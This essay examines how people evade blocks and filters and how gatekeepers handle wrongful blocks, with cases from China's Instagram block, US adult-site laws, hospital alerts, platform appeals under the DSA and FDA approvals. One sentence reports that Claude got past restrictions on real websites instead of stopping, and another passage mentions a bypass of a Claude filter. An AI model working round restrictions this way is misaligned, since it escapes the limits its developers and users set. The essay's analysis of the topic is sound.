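If setting up a workaround takes $10 worth of time and effort, and each use then brings a net benefit of 20 cents, the setup is worthwhile only for someone who expects to use it more than 50 times. Heavy users will therefore evade the block, while occasional users will give up. Once someone has set up a workaround, getting round the next block takes little effort.

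The Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong. People in mainland China could then reach the site only through software such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes an internet connection through another computer. In a sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the number of people posting each day fell from about 6,400 to 3,400, so 53% carried on and the rest had apparently given up. Those who stayed had been getting more likes and comments before the block than those who left, as we would expect if heavy users have more to gain from evasion.

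After China blocked Instagram, one VPN app rose in a day from 1,229th to sixth among the country's most-downloaded iPhone apps. The new VPN users could also reach sites that China had blocked for years. On the day of the block, Twitter sign-ups in mainland China rose by more than 600%. Twitter use did not jump similarly in Hong Kong, where the government did not block Instagram, so interest in the protests probably doesn't explain the rise.

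Almost 80% of the first accounts the new Twitter users followed were about entertainment, the arts or sport. Yet on their second day they mentioned Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, including pages about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, also got more views. Political scientists call this a gateway effect, because people who get round a block for one purpose can then easily reach other forbidden material.

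Posts with locations attached come from a small and perhaps unusual minority of users, but the app rankings and Wikipedia views support the same account. The conditions also favoured evasion, because the block was sudden, Instagram had no close Chinese substitute, and people did not expect punishment for using a VPN. By contrast, China slowed Google's services for years before blocking them completely in 2014, which may have given users time to drift away. In the months after the Instagram block, VPNs became harder to use in China, which raised K for anyone who hadn't yet learnt to use one.

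American laws on pornography have since produced a similar test. Since 2023, 25 states have required adult websites to check their visitors' ages. Some prominent sites, including Pornhub, responded by blocking everyone in those states, so adults whom the laws would have let in lost access along with children. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked individuals' browsing to see where the time went. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites:

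- about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws, and carried on as before
- 30 continued on the blocked sites through VPNs
- 10 moved from blocked sites to sites that ignored the laws
- 10 disappeared.

Of the 50 hours that the block affected, people kept 60% by working round it, took 20% to another provider and gave up 20%. These are shares of hours rather than people, so if heavy users are more likely to set up a VPN, as they were in China, more than a fifth of the affected people may have given up. The figures also combine children and adults, so they don't show whether children, whom the laws are meant to protect, gave up more readily.

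Search data support this account, though less precisely. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Age verification and public adaptation*, compared Google searches in states with such a law to an estimate of what they would have been without it. After three months, searches for the main site that complied were down 51%, searches for a site that didn't comply were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. The two site percentages are based on different starting numbers, so their similar size doesn't mean the fall and the rise nearly cancel out.

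An analysis by the Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that the increase in VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks, while a rise in searches for "free porn" showed no sign of fading. People may have kept using VPNs after the increase ended, since someone who has installed one has no need to search for it again.

### New spellings for banned words

Users can sometimes evade a platform's filter without leaving the platform. Instagram banned searches for several tags used by communities that promote eating disorders, and added warnings to others. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor and co-authors studied 2.5 million posts by these communities between 2011 and 2014, and found that users had adopted altered spellings of the restricted tags. Instagram's rules didn't cover the new spellings, so members who knew them could still find one another.

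A follow-up paper, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. This may be partly an arms race, but people also use unusual spellings to show that they belong to a group, as Stewart and colleagues point out. A teenager who copies a spelling from her friends may not know that it once got round a ban. So the bans may have started the practice but not caused all of its later growth.

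Respelling a banned word has a much lower K than using a VPN. Only one person has to think of a new spelling, and everybody else can copy it from a post. Instagram has to notice each new spelling before it can restrict it. A ban on a word is therefore likely to lose its effect faster than a ban on a site, at least among people who talk to each other.

### Rules that get in the way of work

Employees blocked by a rule usually can't switch to another provider without changing jobs, and giving up may mean not doing the work. Their remaining options are to work round the rule or conceal what they are doing. The security researchers Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed employees about security rules and proposed that each person has a "compliance budget", a limited amount of effort they are willing to put into following the rules before they start skipping some of what the rules require.

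If this is right, gatekeepers in the same organisation compete for the same goodwill. Suppose an office worker will put up with 15 minutes of security tasks a day. A badly designed login takes 12 minutes and encrypting a sensitive file takes five. She may skip the encryption, even though it protects far more than the login. The encryption team would then see a careless employee, when the problem was another team's login. Interviews are good evidence of how people explain their own behaviour, but they can't measure a budget of this kind, and people who break rules have a reason to blame the rules.

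Hospitals have a more dangerous version of this problem. Before giving a patient a drug, a nurse scans barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug, and a computer checks that they match. Koppel and co-authors documented how hospital staff worked round such systems. If the wristband is unreadable or the scanner's battery is flat, the patient still needs the drug, so the nurse has to record it some other way. If the nurse scans a patient barcode that isn't attached to the patient, the record shows a successful check that could not have caught a mix-up.

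The nurse in this situation may agree entirely with the purpose of the check, unlike someone who uses a VPN to reach a forbidden site. A working scanner would help her much more than a stricter rule or a harsher penalty. AI agents have also worked around restrictions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by getting past a restriction instead of stopping.

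### Warnings that nobody reads

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, high doses and dangerous drug combinations. Doctors can usually override a warning, so it isn't a full veto, but it stops the prescription until they respond. Hospital studies have repeatedly found that doctors override most of these warnings.

A high override rate is hard to interpret. If only five of every 100 alerts matter, a doctor who reads them all carefully will override 95, and one who dismisses them all unread will override 100. The rates are nearly the same, but the second doctor misses all five real dangers. The only way to tell the two doctors apart is to check which alerts they overrode.

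Careful doctors can also stop paying attention to alerts through habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. A doctor stops to read the first alert, but by the hundredth, dismissing the box is part of the routine of writing a prescription, and the doctor may click before taking in the warning. This can happen without doctors deciding to ignore the alerts, so telling them to pay more attention is unlikely to help for long.

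Useless alerts also take up the doctor's time. If an alert takes ten seconds to read and only five in every 100 matter, the doctor spends 200 seconds reading for each useful warning. If the hospital could remove 90 of the 95 useless alerts, half of the remaining ten would matter, and the reading time per useful warning would fall to 20 seconds. The doctor would also have good reason to expect the next alert to be worth reading. So adding an alert that is only occasionally right can make all the others less effective, even if it looks harmless on its own.

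Habituation affects people who give approval as well as people who need it. A manager who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row will expect the next one to be harmless, and will nearly always be right. If she stops reading them, her review will stop almost nothing, though each request still has to wait for her signature. She may not notice the change, because her decisions on harmless requests are the same as before.

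### Blocks that users hardly notice

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports almost no reaction to blocking in two experiments on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each experiment had 100,000 users. Nextdoor hid offensive material from a randomly chosen half of them and showed everything to the rest.

The 2022 trial hid offensive comments only after another user had reported them. Many people had already read them by then, so views of such comments fell by just 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, a program scored posts and comments almost as soon as users wrote them, and the filter hid those with high scores. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

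In both trials, the filter had no measurable effect on how often people visited Nextdoor, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive posts they wrote. The trials were large enough to detect very small effects, so Grüning and Katsaros think the explanation is the kind of filtering. People weren't told when their posts were hidden, so they had nothing to react to.

This differs from the Instagram block in China, which nobody could miss. People can't reword a post to get past a filter if they don't know it has been hidden. But the Nextdoor trials are weaker evidence about evasion than their size suggests.

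Nextdoor divided its trials by reader, not by author. The filter hid an offensive post from readers in one half of the trial, while readers in the other half could still see it, regardless of which half the author was in. The trials therefore tested whether people behave differently when they see fewer offensive posts, not whether authors behave differently when a platform hides their posts.

The other explanation is that most readers lost very little. In the second trial, users without the filter saw only about one offensive post in every 1,700 they viewed. Removing nearly all of those would hardly change what a typical user saw, so it isn't surprising that people carried on as before. By contrast, the people who lost access to Instagram had been using it every day.

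The filter also wasn't completely invisible. In the first trial, readers had a switch that would show all the comments on a post, but they used it in under 1% of the cases where it appeared, presumably because few people want to read more insults from their neighbours. People who can see a block and have an easy, permitted way round it still won't use it unless they want what is blocked.

Telling people about a block can also improve what they post later. Grüning and Katsaros describe a study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues that compared comments Facebook removed, with a notice to the commenter, with comments it hid without telling them. Commenters were less likely to post similar comments after a removal, while hiding had no significant effect. The notice may have taught them where the limit was, although removal and hiding differ in other ways. On Twitter, a prompt asking people to reconsider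 an offensive reply before sending it also reduced their later offensive tweets.

A gatekeeper that hides its blocks, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable, loses both the complaints about its mistakes and the chance to change people's behaviour.

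## When stricter blocking protects less

Most people who get round a block want something harmless, but the workarounds they find and share also help people who want to do harm. A gatekeeper that blocks more can therefore end up protecting less, through a feedback loop:

1. The gatekeeper wrongly blocks a lot of harmless requests.
2. Some of the people behind them find a workaround, get used to it and tell others.
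3. People with harmful requests use the same workaround.
4. The gatekeeper sees more misses and lowers its blocking threshold.
5. It then blocks more harmless requests, and more people go looking for a workaround.

People can quickly teach each other how to evade a block. Just after China blocked Instagram in 2014, users of one online forum were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials a minute, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*. Anyone could follow the tutorials, whatever they wanted a VPN for.

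The fourth step depends on how people evade. If a criminal disguises a payment to get it past a bank, investigators may trace it back to the bank, which then tightens its checks. If he uses hawala instead, the harm continues, but the loop stops because the bank sees one fewer suspicious customer and may conclude that its strictness is working.

Even a complete loop may level off. Suppose every 100 extra wrongful blocks lead to three more misses, and the gatekeeper reacts to each miss by wrongly blocking 20 more people. The first 100 blocks then lead to another 60, and those to another 36, until the total levels off at 250. If the gatekeeper reacted to each miss with 40 wrongful blocks, each round would be 20% bigger than the last.

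### The break-even point

In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the looser gate stopped 10 harmful requests. The stricter gate, which also blocked the doubtful requests, stopped 14.5. Both figures were calculated for a case in which nobody evaded the gate.

Suppose 10% of the harmful requesters evade the looser gate, so it stops only 9. If a share e of them evade the stricter gate, the stricter gate stops 14.5 × (1 − e), which is fewer than 9 when e is above about 38%.

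If the stricter gate stops fewer harmful requests than the looser one, a larger loss from each miss increases its disadvantage. Blocking the doubtful requests was clearly right in the case where a miss meant a loss of 100,000 and nobody evaded.

However, the stricter gate does worse only if it drives away people whom the looser gate was stopping. If the original ten still evade at a 10% rate, the stricter gate stops nine of them and loses no protection, even if all the newly blocked harmful requesters evade. For the stricter gate to protect less, the wrongful blocks in the doubtful group must therefore make evasion easier for the high-risk group.

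This could happen because the stricter gate wrongly blocks 985.5 people instead of 90, which gives 11 times as many harmless people a reason to look for a workaround. Harmless evaders also make using the workaround much weaker grounds for suspicion. If 10% of everyone blocked evades the looser gate, one evader in 10 is harmful. If 38% evade the stricter gate, one in 69 is harmful.

### Evidence for the loop

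Researchers have measured some of these links together, but none of the cases below covers the whole loop.

| Setting | Links with evidence from the same setting | Links that people only infer |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram in China | A block led to new VPN users, who reached other forbidden sites | Whether the censors lost control overall |
| US adult websites | A block led to VPN use and moves to other sites | Whether children became less safe |
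| Claude Fable 5 | A bypass led to a stricter filter and more wrongful blocks | Whether those blocks led to evasion that helped attackers |
| Bank account closures | None | Whether customers move to informal channels and give criminals cover there |

The Chinese case comes closest to showing that stricter blocking can protect less. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages rose by about 160,000 on the day China blocked Instagram. By 1 November, Chinese-language Twitter accounts had 33,750 more followers than their earlier growth predicted. The government later made VPNs harder to use, as the loop predicts. But nearly half of the Instagram users in the sample stopped posting, so the block also did much of what the government wanted. And the only "harm" was that people could reach material the censors disliked.

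Evasion cancelled most of the effect of blocking adult websites, but Brown and colleagues found that total browsing still fell.

In both cases more than 38% of the affected activity continued by VPN, so the break-even figure looks reachable, but these were ordinary users with a regular habit. The argument depends most on whether harmless people's workarounds increase the number of harmful people who evade, and none of the four cases measures that.

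### Paying to avoid punishment

Economists have studied a similar problem with fines. In the standard model of law enforcement, very high fines look attractive because they deter people cheaply. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily best once the model includes offenders who can spend money to reduce their chance of getting caught.

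Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, use a version of this model in which an offender chooses how much to spend on avoidance, x, to minimise:

p × s + x

Here s is the fine and p is the chance of getting caught, which falls as x rises. Suppose that p is 50/(100 + x), with x in dollars. The offender's best choices are then:

| Fine | Spending on avoidance | Chance of getting caught | Expected fine | Total cost of offending |
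|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | 50% | $100 | $100 |
| $800 | $100 | 25% | $200 | $300 |
| $3,200 | $300 | 12.5% | $400 | $700 |

The highest fine still deters the most people, since only someone who gains more than $700 from the crime will commit it. But each person who commits it spends $300 on hiding. That money is wasted, whereas a fine goes to the public. In Friehe and Miceli's model, a higher fine can increase crime only if the authorities respond by putting less effort into enforcement. So the model shows why harsh penalties can be wasteful, but gives little support to the idea that they make people less safe.

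Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, show that tougher punishment or enforcement may increase crime. This could happen, for example, if an offender can reuse whatever he buys to avoid detection, as a user can reuse a VPN. Suppose a fraudster could commit five frauds worth $300 each and five worth $50 each. The expected fine is $100 per fraud, or $10 if he buys an $800 false identity. He does best without the identity, and commits only the five large frauds. If the government doubles the fine, his expected fine is $200 per fraud without the identity and $20 with it. He now does better to buy the identity, and once he has it, the small frauds are worth committing too, so he commits ten frauds instead of five.

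Nussim and Tabbach also find that better legal alternatives reduce both crime and avoidance. A gatekeeper could similarly reduce demand for workarounds by giving harmless users a quick, honest way to get access.

Other economists defend high penalties. In *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, Langlais extends Malik's model and finds that the maximum fine is best whenever offenders' avoidance responds more to how often authorities punish than to how severely. Tabbach (2010) argues that avoidance can be useful, because it costs offenders money and may replace punishments that cost society more, such as prison.

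A blocking threshold is more like a court's standard of proof than a fine, and the best standard depends on how people evade it. *The Optimal Standard of Proof with Adjudication Avoidance* (Mungan, 2020) considers guilty and innocent people who both spend resources to avoid an audit. If courts demand stronger evidence, people have less to fear from an audit and waste less on avoiding it, so the best standard is stricter than "more likely than not". *Mimicking, errors, and the optimal standard of proof* (Mungan and Samuel, 2019) finds that the best standard is weaker than "more likely than not" when guilty people spend resources to look innocent. By analogy, a gatekeeper may need to block less readily if people are hiding from it, and more readily if harmful people are disguising their requests.

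### Gaming a known rule

Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, studies people who disguise themselves to get past a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule, and a "Contestant", who can change what the rule measures at a cost. The Contestant does so only if being accepted is worth more than that cost.

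Their example is a school that wants to admit children who will do well. The number of books in a child's home predicts this well, but if the school used it, parents could fill their attics with unread books.

Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books. A place is worth $1,000 to a family, and a book costs $10. Families will buy up to 100 books to get in, so almost any family can meet a bar of 100. If the school raises the bar to 200, only families that already have at least 100 books will find it worth meeting. The school admits the children it wanted, but a family with 120 books has to spend $800 on 80 books it doesn't need.

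In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average cost of this kind to qualified people the "social burden". They prove that, for a broad class of costs, the social burden always rises when an institution raises its bar to become more accurate despite gaming. Past a certain point, raising the bar further also makes the institution less accurate.

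The burden may also be unequal. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. If each extra point costs everyone the same, raising the score required for a loan widens the gap between what the two groups must spend to qualify. Milli and colleagues assumed that cost instead of measuring it, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size in dollars.

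They also point out that people take time to learn how to game a rule. Self-published romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to swap tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. An institution could start with a low bar and raise it only as the tricks spread, which would spare honest people some of the burden.

Stricter blocking can also stop adding protection when nobody cheats. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, by Chen, Hossain and Chen, models drug companies deciding whether a trial is worth its cost. Once the approval test is strict enough that only companies with effective drugs expect to profit, making it stricter keeps out no more bad drugs but can keep out good ones. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion, the paper estimates that this point comes when a drug no better than existing ones has a 10% to 20% chance of passing. The usual standard is stricter,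 at 5%. But the model assumes that companies know how well their drugs work before the trial, which is often what the trial is meant to find out.

### More attacks on a better filter

An attacker can also respond to a filter by sending more malicious messages. *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers* (Ball, Bono and colleagues, 2022) models an email filter, a reader for whom checking messages takes effort, and an attacker who chooses how many malicious messages to send. The attacker sends as many as possible without making the reader suspicious enough to start checking.

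Suppose readers trust their inbox as long as no more than 5% of it is malicious. Without a filter, an attacker can send 50 malicious messages for every 950 genuine ones. A filter that stops 80% of malicious messages and 10% of genuine ones delivers 855 genuine messages, so the attacker can get 45 malicious ones through by sending 225. The inbox is still 5% malicious. Readers receive five fewer malicious messages but lose 95 genuine ones.

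The reader is worse off even though slightly less harm gets through. The filter's operator would do better to promise never to block anything, but the attacker wouldn't believe it, because an operator with a fairly accurate filter always has a reason to block the messages already arriving.

In this model, the filter becomes more accurate, not stricter. The result also depends on attackers being able to send more messages at almost no cost. When Ball and colleagues held the number of attacks fixed and gave the filter and reader the same interests, a more accurate filter never hurt. The argument therefore applies well to phishing but poorly to someone who wants a single dangerous answer from a chatbot.

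### When the loop breaks

The loop fails if harmful people have to give up too much to evade the gatekeeper. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer whose message links to malicious software. Removing the link may get the message past a filter, but it also makes the message useless to the spammer. A gatekeeper that looks for something a harmful request needs is much harder to evade than one that looks for a word.

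The loop also fails if harmless and harmful people use different workarounds. A toxicologist who asks a colleague instead of a chatbot doesn't help a poisoner. During Prohibition, by contrast, Americans still drank about 60% to 70% as much alcohol as before, often buying it from people who sold other illegal goods. The Netherlands later allowed coffee shops to sell cannabis, partly to keep buyers away from sellers of harder drugs.

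People can't learn to evade a block they don't notice. Most of the theory assumes they know the rule exactly, as *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out. If the gatekeeper keeps its rule secret, people have to work it out from examples. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions.

Even a block that experts can easily evade may be worth having, because small obstacles put off a lot of people. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools against censorship, describes how the Chinese government slows down websites and hides search results. These measures don't make information impossible to find, but they have large effects on what people read. By a rough estimate, before China blocked Instagram, internet users in Hong Kong were 65 times as likely as those in mainland China to post on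 Twitter on a given day, even though VPNs were not very hard to get. Part of that gap may be because mainland users had popular Chinese alternatives to Twitter.

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a program, 90 of them casually and 10 of them experts. A block makes 80 of the casual users give up but stops none of the experts. If everyone would do the same amount of harm, the block prevents 80% of it. If each expert would do 50 times as much harm as a casual user, it prevents only about 14%, which may still be worth the inconvenience to harmless users. But if the gatekeeper tightens the block every time an expert gets through, experts will still get through, and more harmless users will give up or learn the experts' methods.

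## Making institutions pay for wrongful blocks

A penalty for wrongful blocks works only if somebody finds them. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the gatekeeper stopped over-blocking once the penalty for each wrongful block exceeded about 5 units, half the real harm of the block. If only one wrongful block in 50 is found, the penalty has to exceed about 250 units to have the same effect. An institution that can't set a penalty that large has to find more of the mistakes, or discourage needless caution without looking for mistakes. Takáts's fee for each suspicious activity report does the latter, since banks would pay it on good reports too.

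### Reasons and appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) tries to bring platforms' wrongful blocks to light in three steps:

1. The platform tells the user why it removed a post or suspended an account. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), this statement must give the facts, the rule that the user broke and the ways to challenge the decision, and must disclose any use of automation.
2. The user can complain to the platform, which must look at its decision again.
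3. The user can take the dispute to one of eleven certified outside bodies. These currently charge users nothing and send the bill to the platform. Their rulings don't bind the platform, but it must engage with them in good faith.

People who report a post that the platform leaves up can also complain and go to an outside body. This is a sensible precaution, because the officials in Prendergast's model gave in to applicants when only those who were refused could complain.

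| Step | Number, July to December 2025 | Share that went against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | 630 million, from eight social platforms | – |
| Complaint to the platform | 45.3 million decided | 39.1% |
| Outside dispute | 7,770 decided | 85.5% |

The count of statements comes from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). Maynard compiled the other figures in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* from the platforms' own reports, which also cover shops such as SHEIN and Amazon. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a lower reversal rate for the DSA's first two years, 30% of 165 million appealed decisions.

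A duty to give reasons makes blocking take more effort if somebody has to think of a reason, but using a template takes almost none. Eight platforms sent 630 million statements of reasons in six months, or about 40 a second, so programs must write nearly all of them. Trujillo and colleagues found that Pinterest put 99% of its entries in the public database of these statements under "Other", with the label "Pin". The notice sent to the user may contain more detail than the database entry. Its main value is that it lets the user know what to appeal against.

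Users win many outside disputes by default. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Ireland, asks the platform for the disputed post, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). If the post doesn't arrive within 30 days, the body may decide for the user without seeing it. It made 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions this way in the year to March 2026. Users won 88% of all its decisions, but only 59% of those in which it saw the content.

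Appeals Centre Europe's latest figures are higher. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) says it received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and overturned about three-quarters of the decisions it could review. The increase doesn't necessarily mean platforms have got worse, because the mix of cases has changed. The centre began taking disputes about scams in December 2025, and users won 80% of the first 45 it decided.

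These disputes also don't show that platforms generally block too much. In the year to March, the centre overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave a post up. Three campaign groups brought nearly half of the reviewed cases about posts left up, and presumably chose strong ones.

### Why few people appeal

TikTok sent about 169 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025 and reported 15.4 million complaints, or one for every 11 statements. Outside disputes are far rarer. Maynard counted 14,989 across all the very large platforms, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided.

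For most people, a lost post isn't worth the trouble of an appeal. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide a case, by which time a post about last weekend's football is out of date. Many users have also never heard of the outside bodies that settle these disputes. The centre complains that platforms do too little to tell them, and the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (2026) lists this among five problem areas.

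Users who win a dispute may not get their post back either. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. Complainants eventually got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, but in under 7% of cases against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. If a dispute takes 20 minutes to file, users of Meta's platforms spend an average of nearly five hours on forms for each success.

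Complaining can be risky. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly make plainly unfounded complaints, and Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in six months, of which YouTube made 1.52 million. YouTube also reversed its original decision in only 9.6% of the complaints it decided. It may receive many unfounded complaints, or it may be too hard on people with a fair case. The published totals are consistent with both explanations.

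Regulators can remove some of the obstacles. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission legally bound Meta to its promises to simplify reports and complaints and gave it four months to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal posts in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

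### What a reversal rate measures

Because so few people appeal, the share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of the share of blocks that are wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, each from a different user, and 100 of the removals are wrong. If 30 of the wronged users appeal and so do 30 of the other 900, a perfect review will grant half of the appeals, although only a tenth of the removals were wrong. If another 240 users whose posts were rightly removed also appeal, the success rate falls to 10%, although the number of wrong removals hasn't changed.

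Appeals can still be used to calculate a platform's minimum error rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that a platform admits a mistake when it reverses a removal on the original evidence. Dividing these reversals by all removals gives the minimum, regardless of who chose to appeal. In the paper's example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. At least 4.7% were wrong, so it broke its promise. The platform could object that some reversals were goodwill gestures or relied on new evidence, but it would have kept its promise only if that were true of more than 36% of them.

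The same calculation for TikTok gives about 7.1 million reversals, or 4% of its statements of reasons. This is a rough minimum, because some complaints concern posts that TikTok left up and others concern decisions from before July. The true error rate could be far higher, since nobody appealed most decisions.

A platform can make its figures look better by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any mistakes. The DSA strengthens this incentive because it requires platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated systems but doesn't define accuracy. A platform may therefore count every decision that no complaint overturned as accurate. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, want platforms to declare a limit on errors in advance and calculate it separately from appeals. The DSA doesn't require such a limit. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often a real platform would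 exceed such a limit.

### Who pays for a dispute

The outside bodies charge the platform whether it wins or loses, which weakens its incentive to be right. Suppose each dispute costs the platform €100, and people dispute 2% of its wrong decisions and 1% of its right ones. A wrong decision then costs it €2 on average and a right one €1, so getting a decision right saves it only €1. If it paid only when it lost, it would save €2.

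The economist Lenka Fiala and the legal scholar Martin Husovec tested a version of the second rule in a laboratory game in 2018 and 2019. The complainant paid a non-trivial fee. If the complaint succeeded, the platform refunded the fee and paid the dispute body. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) recounts that players acting as platforms made more accurate decisions when this system was available. Rulings in the game were also binding, unlike those under the DSA.

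The final law allows a small fee for users, but competition has removed it, because users choose which body hears their case and a body that charges will lose cases to one that doesn't. Hungary's body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues think the system now rewards the number of disputes instead of the quality of decisions. They run a working group for platforms, which pay for the disputes, while the dispute bodies gain from more cases, so neither side is neutral.

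A fee would also deter people with good cases. If it cut the share of wrong decisions that people dispute from 2% to 1%, the platform would again gain only about €1 by being right. A refundable fee therefore works best if it is small enough for an honest user to risk and large enough to deter someone from filing hundreds of hopeless disputes.

### Damages for false copyright notices

Under the DMCA, the victim of a false takedown notice can claim damages and legal fees, but must prove that the sender knew the claim was false, which is very hard. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a mother sued after Universal had YouTube remove a short video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. But it also held that an honest belief that the use isn't fair is enough, even if it's unreasonable, so a careless sender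 is safer from liability than one who checks and learns that the use is fair.

Many victims have lost too little to go to court. Suppose a false notice costs a blogger $200, and one victim in 100 sues and wins. If the award only covers the loss, the sender expects to pay $2 per notice. The award would have to be $20,000 for the expected payment to match the harm. Copyright owners can already get similarly outsized awards, since a court can grant them far more than the loss they can prove. An anonymous sender, like the one who had the Press Gazette article removed from Google's results, may pay nothing.

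A fixed minimum award for false notices would help, but people would abuse it if it covered honest mistakes. Pirate sites could threaten to sue small photographers over every slip, and some photographers would stop sending valid notices. Congress could limit the award to cases where the sender knew the notice was false or didn't bother to check it.

Even a large award would leave the platform's veto almost free, because the sender of the notice would pay it. The platform would benefit only indirectly, by receiving fewer bad notices.

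### Deadlines

Appeals and damages come after a decision, so they don't help someone who is still waiting for one. A deadline makes the gatekeeper accountable for delay. Congress expects the FDA to act on 90% of standard drug applications within ten months, and gives it six months for drugs that could benefit patients more.

Carpenter and Grimmer (2007), in *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, treat such a deadline as a bonus for approving a drug in time. In their model, the regulator approves a drug once the accumulating evidence passes a bar. The bar is high because approval is hard to undo, while waiting brings more information. The bonus lowers the bar until the deadline, and then the bar jumps back up. A drug that nearly passed on the last day would need much better evidence the next day, so approvals should bunch just before the deadline and almost stop just after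 it.

The lower bar also lets through more bad drugs. *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) finds that mistaken approvals may rise exponentially with the size of the bonus. Review times can also become less predictable even as the average falls, which makes it harder for a company to plan a launch.

In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had already found signs of this in real approvals. Drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data and the finding. The pattern could also arise because easy drugs pass early, leaving the difficult ones for the last weeks. But drugs approved soon after a deadline took even longer to review, so if they turn out safer than the last-minute approvals, haste is the more likely cause. Safety problems are also only part of the effect, because some patients benefited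 from getting the drugs sooner.

In the model, only approval earns the bonus, but the FDA can also meet its real deadline by turning a drug down. If a gatekeeper faces no penalty for refusing, a deadline may simply make it refuse faster.

Some rules treat silence as approval. If a user validly contests a copyright takedown, the website must restore the post unless the complainant goes to court in time. Appeals Centre Europe's default decisions work similarly, although platforms can ignore them. A gatekeeper can get around such a rule by asking a question on the last day to restart the deadline, much as ethics boards can keep asking for revisions.

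Attackers can also exploit default approval. Suppose an office can check 100 requests before the deadline, and an attacker sends it one harmful request among 900 routine ones. If the office picks requests at random, the harmful one has an 89% chance of passing unchecked. Default approval therefore suits decisions that the gatekeeper can reverse later, such as restoring a post, but it is a terrible way to handle orders for dangerous viruses.

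### Approval for now

A gatekeeper that can only answer yes or no will get many doubtful cases wrong. In 1988, with tens of thousands of people dying of AIDS each year, activists protested outside the FDA for access to drugs still under development. The agency responded by creating "accelerated approval", which lets a company sell a promising drug after short trials if it runs a larger trial to confirm that the drug works. In 2024 the FDA approved seven drugs this way, six of them for rare diseases.

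*Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025) models early sales as a way to pay for the larger trial. Suppose, with invented figures, that the trial costs $110 million and the drug has a 40% chance of passing it. If the drug would earn $200 million after passing, the company expects only $80 million back and won't run the trial. Now suppose the company could sell to every patient during the trial, earning $100 million and raising later earnings by another $100 million because doctors get to know the drug. It would then expect $220 million back, a profit of $110 million.

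The regulator doesn't need to be that generous. If it allows early sales to a quarter of patients, the company expects $25 million from those sales and $90 million later, which just covers the trial. Fewer patients then take a drug that may not work. In practice, the regulator doesn't know what the trial costs, and the company has reason not to reveal it. Xu and colleagues work out the best single offer for a regulator that has to guess the cost.

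The regulator can also promise in advance to accept weaker evidence at the end, which Xu and colleagues call leniency. Leniency always raises the risk of approving a useless drug, but some trials would never happen without it. Xu and colleagues estimate that the two tools together could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to society.

Conditional approval gives a company a reason to delay bad news, because it can sell the drug until the confirmatory trial is over. The FDA now requires companies to begin that trial before it grants conditional approval. Withdrawing a drug that patients already take may also be harder than refusing to approve it. Of 46 cancer uses that moved from conditional to final approval, nine had no statistically significant evidence of benefit in the medical literature. Some of these approvals may have reflected sensible leniency for rare cancers, but reluctance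 to take a drug away from patients would also explain them.

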